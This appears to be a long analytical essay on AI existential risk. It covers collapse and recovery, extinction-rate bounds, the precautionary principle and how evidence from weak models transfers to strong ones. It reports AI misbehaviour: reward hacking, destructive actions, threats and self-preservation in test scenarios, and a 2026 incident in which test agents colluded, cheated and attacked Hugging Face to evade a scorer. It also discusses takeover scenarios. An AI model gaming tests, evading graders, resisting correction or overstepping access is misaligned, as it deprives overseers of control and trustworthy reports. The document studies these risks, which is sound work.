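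One proposed obstacle to recovery is that miners have already dug up much of the easiest coal to reach. But survivors would have advantages that the first industrialists lacked, including refined metal in the ruins and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible. Someone who argues that fuel shortages would make a collapse permanent has to show that wood, water power and the remaining coal could not support a slower recovery.

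### Losing control for good

Past recoveries from plagues and wars may be a poor guide to whether damage would be permanent, because nothing stayed in power afterwards to prevent recovery. After a plague, the survivors still controlled the farms. Nazi Germany tried to keep what it had conquered, but other states were strong enough to defeat it. A successor could stop people from rebuilding for as long as it stayed in power.

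Other human species may have faced such a successor. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. Neanderthals had survived ice ages and diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, but recovering from those threats did little to protect them from a competitor living on the same land.

This is a serious reply to the evidence from history because it identifies a mechanism that could prevent recovery. But it doesn't show that an AI system could be such a successor. The system would have to gain power and then keep it, and keeping power for a very long time is hard. A ruler has an even chance of ruling for 1,000 years only if the chance of losing power averages no more than about 1 in 1,400 per year.

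Human rulers fall well short of that. They grow old, their heirs fight, their soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and foreign rivals attack them. An AI system that could copy itself would not die of old age, and it might not need human soldiers. It could still face rival systems, broken hardware or disagreements between its own copies. But if another AI system defeated it, people would not necessarily regain power. We therefore need to estimate the chance that people regain control, which may be much smaller than the chance that a particular ruler loses power.

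A gradual loss of influence becomes permanent only if people lose every realistic way to restore it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing decisions to AI is not enough to establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule a system, the means to replace it and institutions that can revise the rules. For example, a city that runs its water supply with AI can take back control if it keeps engineers who can do the work. If those engineers retire and nobody trains replacements, taking back control becomes harder, but the city could still train new ones.

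### What 200,000 years of survival show

Humanity's long survival is evidence about extinction from natural causes, including causes that nobody has identified. The calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues starts from a constant yearly extinction rate, μ. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

e^(−μ*t*)

If the rate of human extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. At a rate of 1 in a million a year, the chance would be about 82 per cent. Humanity's survival for that long is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate.

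To find an upper bound, they look for the rate at which survival would have been a one-in-a-million event:

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

That is the bound of about 1 in 14,000 a year. A less strict standard, under which survival would have been a one-in-ten event, gives 1 in 87,000. Starting the record earlier lowers both:

| Start of the record | Years | Bound, one-in-ten standard | Bound, one-in-a-million standard |
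|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern humans in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"One in a million" is the chance of surviving if the rate were that high. The chance that the rate is that high also depends on how plausible a high rate seemed beforehand.

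Other evidence is consistent with the bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.8 extinctions per million years for a typical mammal species. Mass extinctions, in which many kinds of organism die out worldwide, have happened about once every 30 million years.

The calculation works only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Early humans faced asteroids and volcanoes, but not nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so their survival is no evidence about those. The relevant record for nuclear weapons is 81 years long. Under the one-in-ten standard, a record of that length can't rule out an extinction risk of almost 3 per cent a year. For a technology in use for three years, the record can't rule out a risk of 54 per cent a year. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the actual risk.

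The bound is still useful when modern life makes a natural danger worse. Air travel, for example, can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Someone who puts the yearly extinction risk from natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 is claiming that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the lowest bound in the table is right. That claim needs evidence about how much more easily diseases spread now and how much medicine reduces the risk.

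### The anthropic shadow

Nobody can look back and find their own species' extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors therefore see too few disasters and underestimate the danger. The "shadow" is the set of disasters that would have left nobody to record them.

Imagine 100 planets like Earth. In a given period, each has a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and its people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Fifty planets have no eruption. The other fifty do, and people survive on five of those. Of the 55 planets that still have people, only five, or 1 in 11, had an eruption. People who took 1 in 11 as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

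This factor is larger for deadlier events. For events that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in probabilities based on the historical record. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, because these rely largely on traces found on Earth. Craters on the Moon could provide a less biased record of impacts, but scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely.

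Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out part of the evidence. If the true chance is 50 per cent, survivors will tend to see too few eruptions. But people who don't know the true chance should also count their own survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption in total, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Given that they survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times more likely if the chance is 1 in 2. Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if eruptions were harmless.

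Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would exist whatever happened here. The Martian and a human could have nearly all the same evidence about past eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. The argument assumes that we should match our confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist, which Thomas expects some people to dispute. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the effect, though its author is "extremely uncertain". Thomas's reply seems right to the extent that the weight we give evidence shouldn't depend on whether we could have had different evidence.

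The dispute barely affects the bound on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the shadow by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If this happens by a single chance step, the bound rises from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, however slow the step. The correction is large only if early success is almost impossible. They doubt that it is, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe. On Thomas's analysis, the bound needs no correction.

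The dispute matters more to arguments that small human actions could set off a planetary disaster. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Alexey Turchin accepts the shadow and infers that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. He applies this to runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, Turchin's inference loses its premise, and the case for such fragility has to come from climate science.

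### Ruin and the precautionary principle

In everyday life, people tolerate small risks and learn from the accidents that follow. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that this approach fails when an accident could end everything. They distinguish local harm from systemic harm, which spreads through a whole system. They also distinguish recoverable harm from ruin, such as when a gambler loses everything and can't place another bet.

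They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that is local and recoverable. If an action might cause harm that is both systemic and ruinous, they want its supporters to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They think small-scale nuclear power belongs in the first group because even a bad accident stays regional. They put genetically modified (GM) crops in the second because the plants can crossbreed with wild relatives beyond anyone's control, and farmers grow the same few varieties over vast areas. They exempt vaccination because they see no systemic risk in it.

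For the second group, Taleb and colleagues don't require the usual statistical evidence, because it would arrive too late. A calm period can also hide a serious weakness when event sizes have a heavy tail. Their example is economic data from the 1980s onwards, which looked stable until the 2008 crash. They would instead examine how the parts of a system depend on each other and whether harm could spread through all of it. This can show that ruin is possible, but not how likely it is.

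Repeated exposure is another reason for their caution. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year over 1,000 years, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, the same 63 per cent as in the earlier example about oversight of AI:

| Years | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
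| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That follows only if the exposure continues and the risk doesn't shrink towards zero. If a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year halves every century, the chance of ruin over all future time is only about 13 per cent. The arithmetic is therefore a strong reason to keep reducing a risk, but a weaker reason to refuse a brief one, such as a risk taken while people develop a safer method.

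They also argue that permanent harm is infinite because it continues forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, so no finite benefit could justify the risk.

### Objections to the principle

The neurologist Steven Novella rejects the absolute version in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He imagines an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth, and says he would take the gamble. Running the experiment every year for a million years would raise the total risk only to one in a million, so repeated exposure is a weak objection. A better one is that the physicists might have miscalculated. A one-in-a-million chance of a serious error would matter far more than the one-in-a-trillion risk.

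Novella otherwise accepts near-zero tolerance for risks of human extinction or the ruin of the planet's ecosystems. His main disagreement is about biology. Invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but a new balance then develops. He considers GM crops much less dangerous than invasive species and expects any harm from the crops to be local and finite.

Taleb and colleagues point out that a fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten falls from one metre. Novella agrees, but argues that this counts against their case. He compares each new GM crop to a one-foot fall, and a hundred of those do less harm than one fall from 100 feet. The analogy works only if no crop has an unusually large effect, the effects don't build on each other, and ecosystems recover in between.

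A broader objection is that almost anything could count as systemic. Potatoes, container ships and smartphones all spread around the world, and nobody could have proved in advance that they were safe. Taleb and colleagues answer that people developed the potato gradually, in local conditions that would have stopped a harmful variety from spreading. They add that crossing a road isn't systemic either, because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. In general, they want innovators to keep mistakes small enough for others to learn from.

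This answer narrows the principle but leaves much to judgement. A smartphone's software didn't develop over centuries in separate villages, yet few people would demand near-certain proof of its safety. To decide whether a new product could cause ruin, someone has to know how it spreads and what would stop it, which requires evidence about crops, software or viruses. The principle reduces the need to count past disasters, but people applying it still need evidence about mechanisms. Novella and Taleb's group disagreed about those mechanisms.

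A deeper problem with the argument from infinite harm is that refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. Banning a new method of making vaccines might slightly raise the chance that a plague ends civilisation. If every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, both choices are infinitely bad, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing between them. Comparing the two probabilities avoids this problem, but only by accepting that the size of each probability matters.

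Novella makes a milder version of this point when he notes that doing without GM crops means relying more on other kinds of farming, which have their own risks. Taleb and colleagues reply that using famine to justify GM crops is like urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, and that better economic and agricultural policies would do more to reduce hunger. Their reply has some force if the alternative to possible ruin is a local, recoverable harm, but none if both options could end in ruin.

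The Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle in a decision against GM crops, which Read and Burnham describe in *Risky Business*. The court set that decision aside in 2016 on procedural grounds. Read and Burnham answer the charge that precaution only blocks things by arguing that it can also justify new research or a switch to safer technology.

Taleb and colleagues warn that a threat of ruin does not justify every countermeasure, since a large intervention can create a new systemic risk. They prefer to stop the dangerous activity or put up barriers that keep its failures local.

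## How to carry evidence from weaker AI systems to stronger ones

Nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so evidence about future systems has to come from weaker ones. Biologists face a similar problem when they use rats to find out whether a chemical causes cancer in people. *Across the Boundaries* (2008), by the philosopher Daniel Steel, examines what justifies this kind of inference.

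### The extrapolator's circle

The easiest approach is to assume that rats and people respond alike unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest where researchers know least, because they then know of few differences between the species. A sounder extrapolation needs evidence that the chemical works the same way in both. But researchers who already knew exactly how it works in people would not need the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

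His solution is to compare the two species only at the steps where they are likely to differ, a method he calls comparative process tracing. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Researchers could not ethically test the poison on people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans break it down. The first stage is similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing every step in the human body.

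Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that the aflatoxin researchers had an advantage because people had already eaten the poison and some had developed liver cancer. The question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. The method is much harder to use when neither the cause nor the effect has happened yet. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would work in another, where people might use them as fishing nets. Health records from the second region can't settle this if nobody there has ever had a net. Officials can still check parts of the process, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking residents what they would do with a net.

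Forecasts about much stronger AI are of this harder kind. But AI developers, unlike biologists, can build a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and check whether earlier findings still hold. Following Steel's method, they would concentrate on the steps where strength is likely to matter. For misalignment, they would check how often a system finds a way to score well without doing its job, whether people notice, and whether they can correct it.

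Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, explains why some extrapolations are safe and similar-looking ones are not. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, chemists can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties. They can't infer that all wax melts at 91 °C from a few samples that do, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton concludes that facts about the subject justify an extrapolation, and that no general rule of reasoning can replace them.

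"AI" covers systems as different as chess programs, chatbots and agents, so the fact that some AI systems have failed is little reason to expect stronger ones to fail. A better argument identifies a cause of failure that weak and strong systems share. For example, if developers train a model on people's ratings, it may learn to please the raters instead of being accurate. The next model could have the same fault if developers train it the same way.

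Facts may not settle every dispute about extrapolation. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, argues that the main disagreements come from different views of the proper standards and aims of extrapolation. Two people can agree on the facts of every AI incident and still disagree about the future, because one wants to see an example of a danger before believing in it and the other accepts a plausible mechanism.

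### Lists of failures

Roman Yampolskiy extrapolates directly from weak AI systems to strong ones. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which he wrote with a co-author, lists AI failures since the 1950s. They include a program meant to make discoveries that found ways to cheat instead, an assistant that rescheduled a meeting 50 times by five minutes each, and a factory robot that killed a worker. He generalises that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. He predicts that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable, and that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

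The generalisation is true but weak, since simple appliances eventually fail too. The list supports the prediction about seriousness less than it seems to. Two of the entries with the widest potential reach are the Soviet warning system that falsely reported American missiles in 1983 and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion off American shares before prices largely recovered the same day. Neither required very intelligent software, and both were dangerous because of what people had connected the software to.

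*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes another such case. An American healthcare system used software that screened patients by predicting how much their care would cost. Because less money is spent on Black patients, who have worse access to care, the software rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The software only needed to predict costs to cause this harm, and the extent of the harm depended on how widely hospitals relied on it.

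The scope of a failure depends on a system's access as well as its ability. The two tend to rise together because people give more access to more capable systems. But people choose how much access to give, so forecasting greater harm partly means predicting those choices.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was more cautious than Yampolskiy's list from the same year. They described accidents that a cleaning robot might cause, such as knocking over a vase because that was the quickest way to finish. They called small accidents "a very concrete threat" but thought the risk of larger ones was harder to judge. They also expected reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what the reward was for, to become more common as agents and their surroundings became more complex. They did not claim that small accidents showed how large a future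 one could be.

### Dung's argument from present misalignment

Leonard Dung (2023) goes further than listing present failures, because he first asks what they have in common. His two cases are ChatGPT as it was in January 2023, when it confidently made false statements and users could easily get it to produce offensive ones, and the boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting points.

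Dung first has to show that these systems had the wrong goals and were not just incompetent. He points out that the boat agent's route was harder to find than the ordinary course, and that a less capable agent might have missed the loophole and raced properly. Language models also gave better answers when users reworded their requests, which suggests the models already had the knowledge they needed.

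He then identifies five features of misalignment. It is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect, it is hard to fix, it occurs under different training methods, it makes systems less useful, and some degree of it is the default result of machine learning. From these features, and from some further claims about what stronger systems could do, he concludes that the risk grows with capability. The table shows which part of the risk each of his main premises concerns:

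| Premise | What it concerns | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Some misalignment is the default result of machine learning | Frequency | Present cases |
| It occurs under different training methods | Frequency | Present cases |
| Stronger systems are better at finding loopholes in their rewards | Frequency | Present cases and reasoning about ability |
| People will find it harder to detect in stronger systems | Persistence | Reasoning about ability |
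| Stronger misaligned systems can do more harm | Scope and severity | Reasoning about ability |
| They would have reasons to resist correction, and might succeed | Persistence | Theory |

The present cases mostly support the premises about frequency. The last premise depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal. Dung explains this thesis but says he won't evaluate it. His argument is therefore weakest at the premise that matters most for predicting an existential catastrophe, because a system that people can correct is unlikely to cause permanent harm.

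His two cases also can't show that misalignment is the default, because he chose them for being misaligned. His better evidence is that OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stop ChatGPT from making false statements, trained it to stop, and only partly succeeded. But one of his examples was ChatGPT's claim that 47 is larger than 64. Today's leading models rarely make mistakes that simple, so some of what he counted as misalignment faded as models improved.

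Dung gives two reasons why the risk might be lower for stronger systems. Misaligned systems are less useful, so people have less reason to use them, and a more capable system may infer what people want from feedback more accurately. He thinks the reasons for concern are stronger, but he gives no probability and acknowledges that he has not defended every step from misalignment to existential catastrophe.

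### The case against the step

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI systems exploit loopholes but dispute that people would put such a system in charge of anything important. They expect behavior like the boat agent's to show up early, because a system normally has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can do to the world with the access people have given it, and argue that policy should focus on power.

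One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise had worse safety records than Waymo and fell behind it. Another is a tool that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospital use. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a reason why people adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. But hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool before independent researchers published its failure rate, so a system can be given wide access before anyone has tested it properly. Their later concession that they were too confident about companies' precautions also supports this conclusion.

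They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar criticism of the academic literature. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues think that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how society uses AI.

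This is a fair criticism of papers that simply assume conscious machines, but it has less force against an argument from measured behaviour. Bareis and colleagues could not have included most of the recent measurements, because they ran their search in September 2024 and left out work without peer review, which excludes most company reports and preprints. The criticism does little to weaken Dung's premises about frequency, but it considerably weakens those about resistance and permanence.

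*Position* (2026), a paper on research that describes misbehaving AI in human terms, criticises the measurements and recommends clearer definitions, more varied test material and experiments that identify what causes the behaviour. The cause determines what carries over to stronger systems. A model that writes a threat in an invented office scenario might be imitating fiction in its training data, and developers could perhaps remove that habit by changing the data. If it wrote the threat because threats help it finish tasks, a more capable model might make threats more often.

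Another objection is that the failures found in tests have done little harm. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* (2025) notes that researchers set up most of the known examples deliberately to make misbehaviour more likely. In a case outside such experiments, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system could make certain programs run 100 times faster, then found that the system had exploited a bug in the evaluation. This embarrassed the company but hurt nobody. Agents have since deleted real databases, so it is no longer true that such failures have done no harm, although the losses were small.

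Both sides should expect weak systems to do little harm, because a system with little ability and access can't do much damage whatever its aims. The small losses so far are therefore weak evidence about what a powerful system would do.

### Why success on weak systems may not transfer

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after a system could take over if it tried. Before that point, developers can make mistakes, study them and try again. After it, their safety measures have to work the first time, even though developers have tested these only on systems that could not take over.

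Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't go and repair once it has left. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported thrust in imperial units and another was written for metric ones. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody corrected it before the probe reached Mars.

The comparison shows why a failure after the threshold would be serious. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to explain why a method that worked before the threshold might stop working after it. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar, which led them to ripe fruit and its calories. People today have the same taste, but they can satisfy it with sucralose, which has no calories and which their ancestors lacked. Similarly, training could give an AI system aims that produce good behaviour only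 because the system has no other way to pursue them.

Trott quotes Steel's example of a similar change in a human society. A Malaysian village got an irrigation system that allowed two rice harvests a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But the first crop now had to be harvested quickly to make room for the second, and landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire their neighbours. Wages fell, and landowners no longer had a reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured them workers. Someone who understood the old village perfectly could still have been wrong about the new one, because the irrigation had changed how the village worked.

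One objection is that the threshold may not be sharp. If capability grows gradually, a system slightly past the point where it could take over is very similar to one slightly before it. Developers can test the earlier system, and their findings would only have to carry over to a slightly more capable one. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that even a small difference in ability can greatly change what a system has to gain from misbehaving. That is plausible, but it depends on how systems respond to new opportunities, and researchers could look for early signs of this by giving weaker systems new opportunities under controlled conditions.

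The sugar example also doesn't show how often aims diverge from their original purpose. Many human drives, such as thirst and the urge to protect children, still work much as they did. So even if the argument about the threshold is right, it shows only that tests on weak systems can't guarantee safety. The conclusion in the book's title also requires that a powerful system's aims would almost certainly be bad for people.

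### The same standard for failures and for safety

If strong systems could differ so much from weak ones that good behaviour in the weak ones doesn't carry over, bad behaviour might not carry over either. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because their case depends mainly on how training works rather than on incidents. It is harder to accept for someone who treats every misbehaving chatbot as a warning but dismisses every test a chatbot passes.

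Sceptics who argue that the boat agent provides no evidence about powerful AI can't then cite well-behaved chatbots as evidence that powerful AI will be safe.

A sceptic who ignores AI's record and argues from other technologies, such as cars and vaccines, that have not ended civilisation is also extrapolating. In Norton's terms, the argument needs a fact about AI that makes it similar to cars and vaccines in the ways that kept them under control. Kapoor and Narayanan, to their credit, try to supply such a fact by claiming that people will adopt AI slowly and test it as they go.

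Failures and safety should be judged by the same standard, but one may carry over to stronger AI systems better than the other, depending on what explains each. A toddler who has never opened the medicine cabinet may be too short to reach it, in which case her good record will end when she grows. A child who leaves the cabinet alone because a parent taught her to may keep doing so once she is tall enough. Bad records can end too, as when a learner driver stops stalling with practice. Before anyone extrapolates from an AI system's failures or good behaviour, they need to know what explains them.

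More tests are not a substitute for the explanation. Suppose that 1,000 tests of a weak system reveal no dangerous behaviour, so its rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that a stronger system would behave the same way, and that otherwise its rate would be 10 per cent. Using the 0.3 per cent limit, the estimate for the stronger system is

0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.2%

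Having 10,000 clean tests instead of 1,000 would lower the estimate only to about 2.0 per cent, because nearly all of it comes from the 20 per cent chance that the tests don't apply. Evidence that cut that chance to 5 per cent would lower the estimate to about 0.8 per cent, even with only 1,000 tests. Records of failure have the same limitation: if a weak system misbehaves in a tenth of its tests, measuring that rate more precisely does little to show whether a stronger system would do the same.

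Wrongly expecting a stronger AI system to fail because weaker ones did wastes money and delays useful products, but wrongly expecting it to be safe because weaker ones were could cause irreversible damage. This difference is a reason to demand stronger evidence before relying on a safety record, but it doesn't make failure any more likely.

### Does misbehaviour rise or fall with capability?

Researchers can test whether AI systems depart further from what their designers want as they become more capable, but only across the range of systems that exist. Some early results suggested that they do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* cites a 2022 experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who gave game-playing and control systems slightly wrong rewards and varied how capable the systems were. In one simulation, the system controlled some of the cars near a motorway junction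 and was rewarded for high average speed rather than short journeys. More capable versions learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway kept moving fast. Across the experiments, more capable systems tended to depart further from what the designers wanted, sometimes suddenly.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the evidence mixed. It found some signs that more capable systems exploit flaws in feedback more often, a finding the 2026 edition repeats. But it found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations.

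Anthropic's recent models are the clearest example of misbehaviour becoming rarer as capability rises. In April 2026 the company published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* (2026) quotes the card as describing the model as the "best-aligned model that we have released to date" by a significant margin. According to *Overview* (2026), an independent summary of the card, the rate of destructive actions in Anthropic's tests was 0.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent two generations earlier. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, notes that the model still makes all the familiar overeager mistakes, but reportedly less often than any earlier model.

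Anthropic nevertheless concludes in the card that Mythos Preview probably poses a greater alignment-related risk than any of its earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison of the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because the guide's skill takes them to more dangerous places. Anthropic adds in its risk report on the model that people let it work more autonomously than earlier models, and that its skill in software and cybersecurity makes it better at getting around restrictions.

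A drop in the failure rate from 25 to 0.8 per cent is a reduction by a factor of about 31. If people gave the new model 40 times as many tasks of the same kind, the total number of destructive actions would still rise by 28 per cent. If they gave it the same number of tasks but each failure did 100 times as much damage, the total damage would roughly triple. A lower failure rate alone therefore can't show that the overall risk has fallen.

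Anthropic both trained the model and designed the tests, so outside measurements would be stronger evidence. The improvement also has not continued with every release. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic rates the newer Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, about level with Claude Opus 4.8, and ahead of all its other earlier models.

Other researchers have found much higher rates in scenarios designed to tempt a system. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten model variants as agents in situations where loyalty or self-preservation could lead them to act harmfully. Their misbehaviour rates ranged from 22 to 98 per cent, with eight of the ten above 65 per cent. Versions trained to reason at length deceived people less than the standard versions, but their rate of openly harmful action rose to around 80 per cent. Greater ability changed the kind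 of misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, where such temptations are rarer, so they are compatible with Anthropic's much lower figures.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the study used eight questions that its researchers had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Later researchers have used broader sets of questions and have asked whether larger models are more vulnerable to the effect.

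Studies disagree on whether larger models are more susceptible to misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared three model sizes and found the larger ones more susceptible, in line with earlier work. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models and found the two newest the least susceptible, although the trend was not consistent across all eight. Judging by their names, these two are also larger than at least three of the others. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, with an average shift of 0.001.

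The disagreement may arise partly because the scores reflect ability as well as aims. Two of the models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lost more than five percentage points of ability during the harmful training, and a less competent model can score worse without having acquired worse aims. In the experiment with three model sizes, further training partly or fully reversed the harm in every model except the smallest one trained on code. This is encouraging evidence that the harm need not persist, at least when developers know that something has gone wrong and still control the model.

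### Consistent and erratic failures

A system can fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much each contributes by asking models the same question many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, so it is large if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Variance is large if its answers keep changing. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if every mistake is erratic.

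Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, they took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain it.

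The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as erratic as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20 from bias and 0.20 from variance, and a larger model has 0.03 from bias and 0.07 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 50 to 70 per cent, but the larger model makes fewer consistent mistakes and fewer erratic ones. Even when incoherence is high, a small remaining bias could do most of the harm if it concerns something important.

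In an argument about existential catastrophe, the result mainly affects the step that claims the harm would be permanent. An erratic system could still crash a power grid, but to keep control of the world for centuries it would have to pursue the same aim consistently. If stronger systems fail more erratically, accidents may remain common while a lasting takeover becomes less likely.

That inference also goes beyond the evidence, which comes from questions and tasks with known right answers and from models released in 2025 or earlier. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several of a model's answers makes its errors less incoherent. A company that ran many copies of a system and acted on their average answer would remove much of the erratic behaviour, leaving the mistakes that the copies consistently share.

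## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, judged step by step

People have cited the July attack on Hugging Face both as a step towards permanently losing control of AI and as an ordinary engineering failure. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a long report about it on 26 August 2026, so there is enough evidence to apply the checks one by one.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information.

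### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can break into software through one specified weakness. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off.

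Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started leaving messages where other agents could find them. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

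The agents already knew how to produce the right answers. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they looked for information on how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents could have got full marks by submitting their answers, so they didn't need the attack even to cheat.

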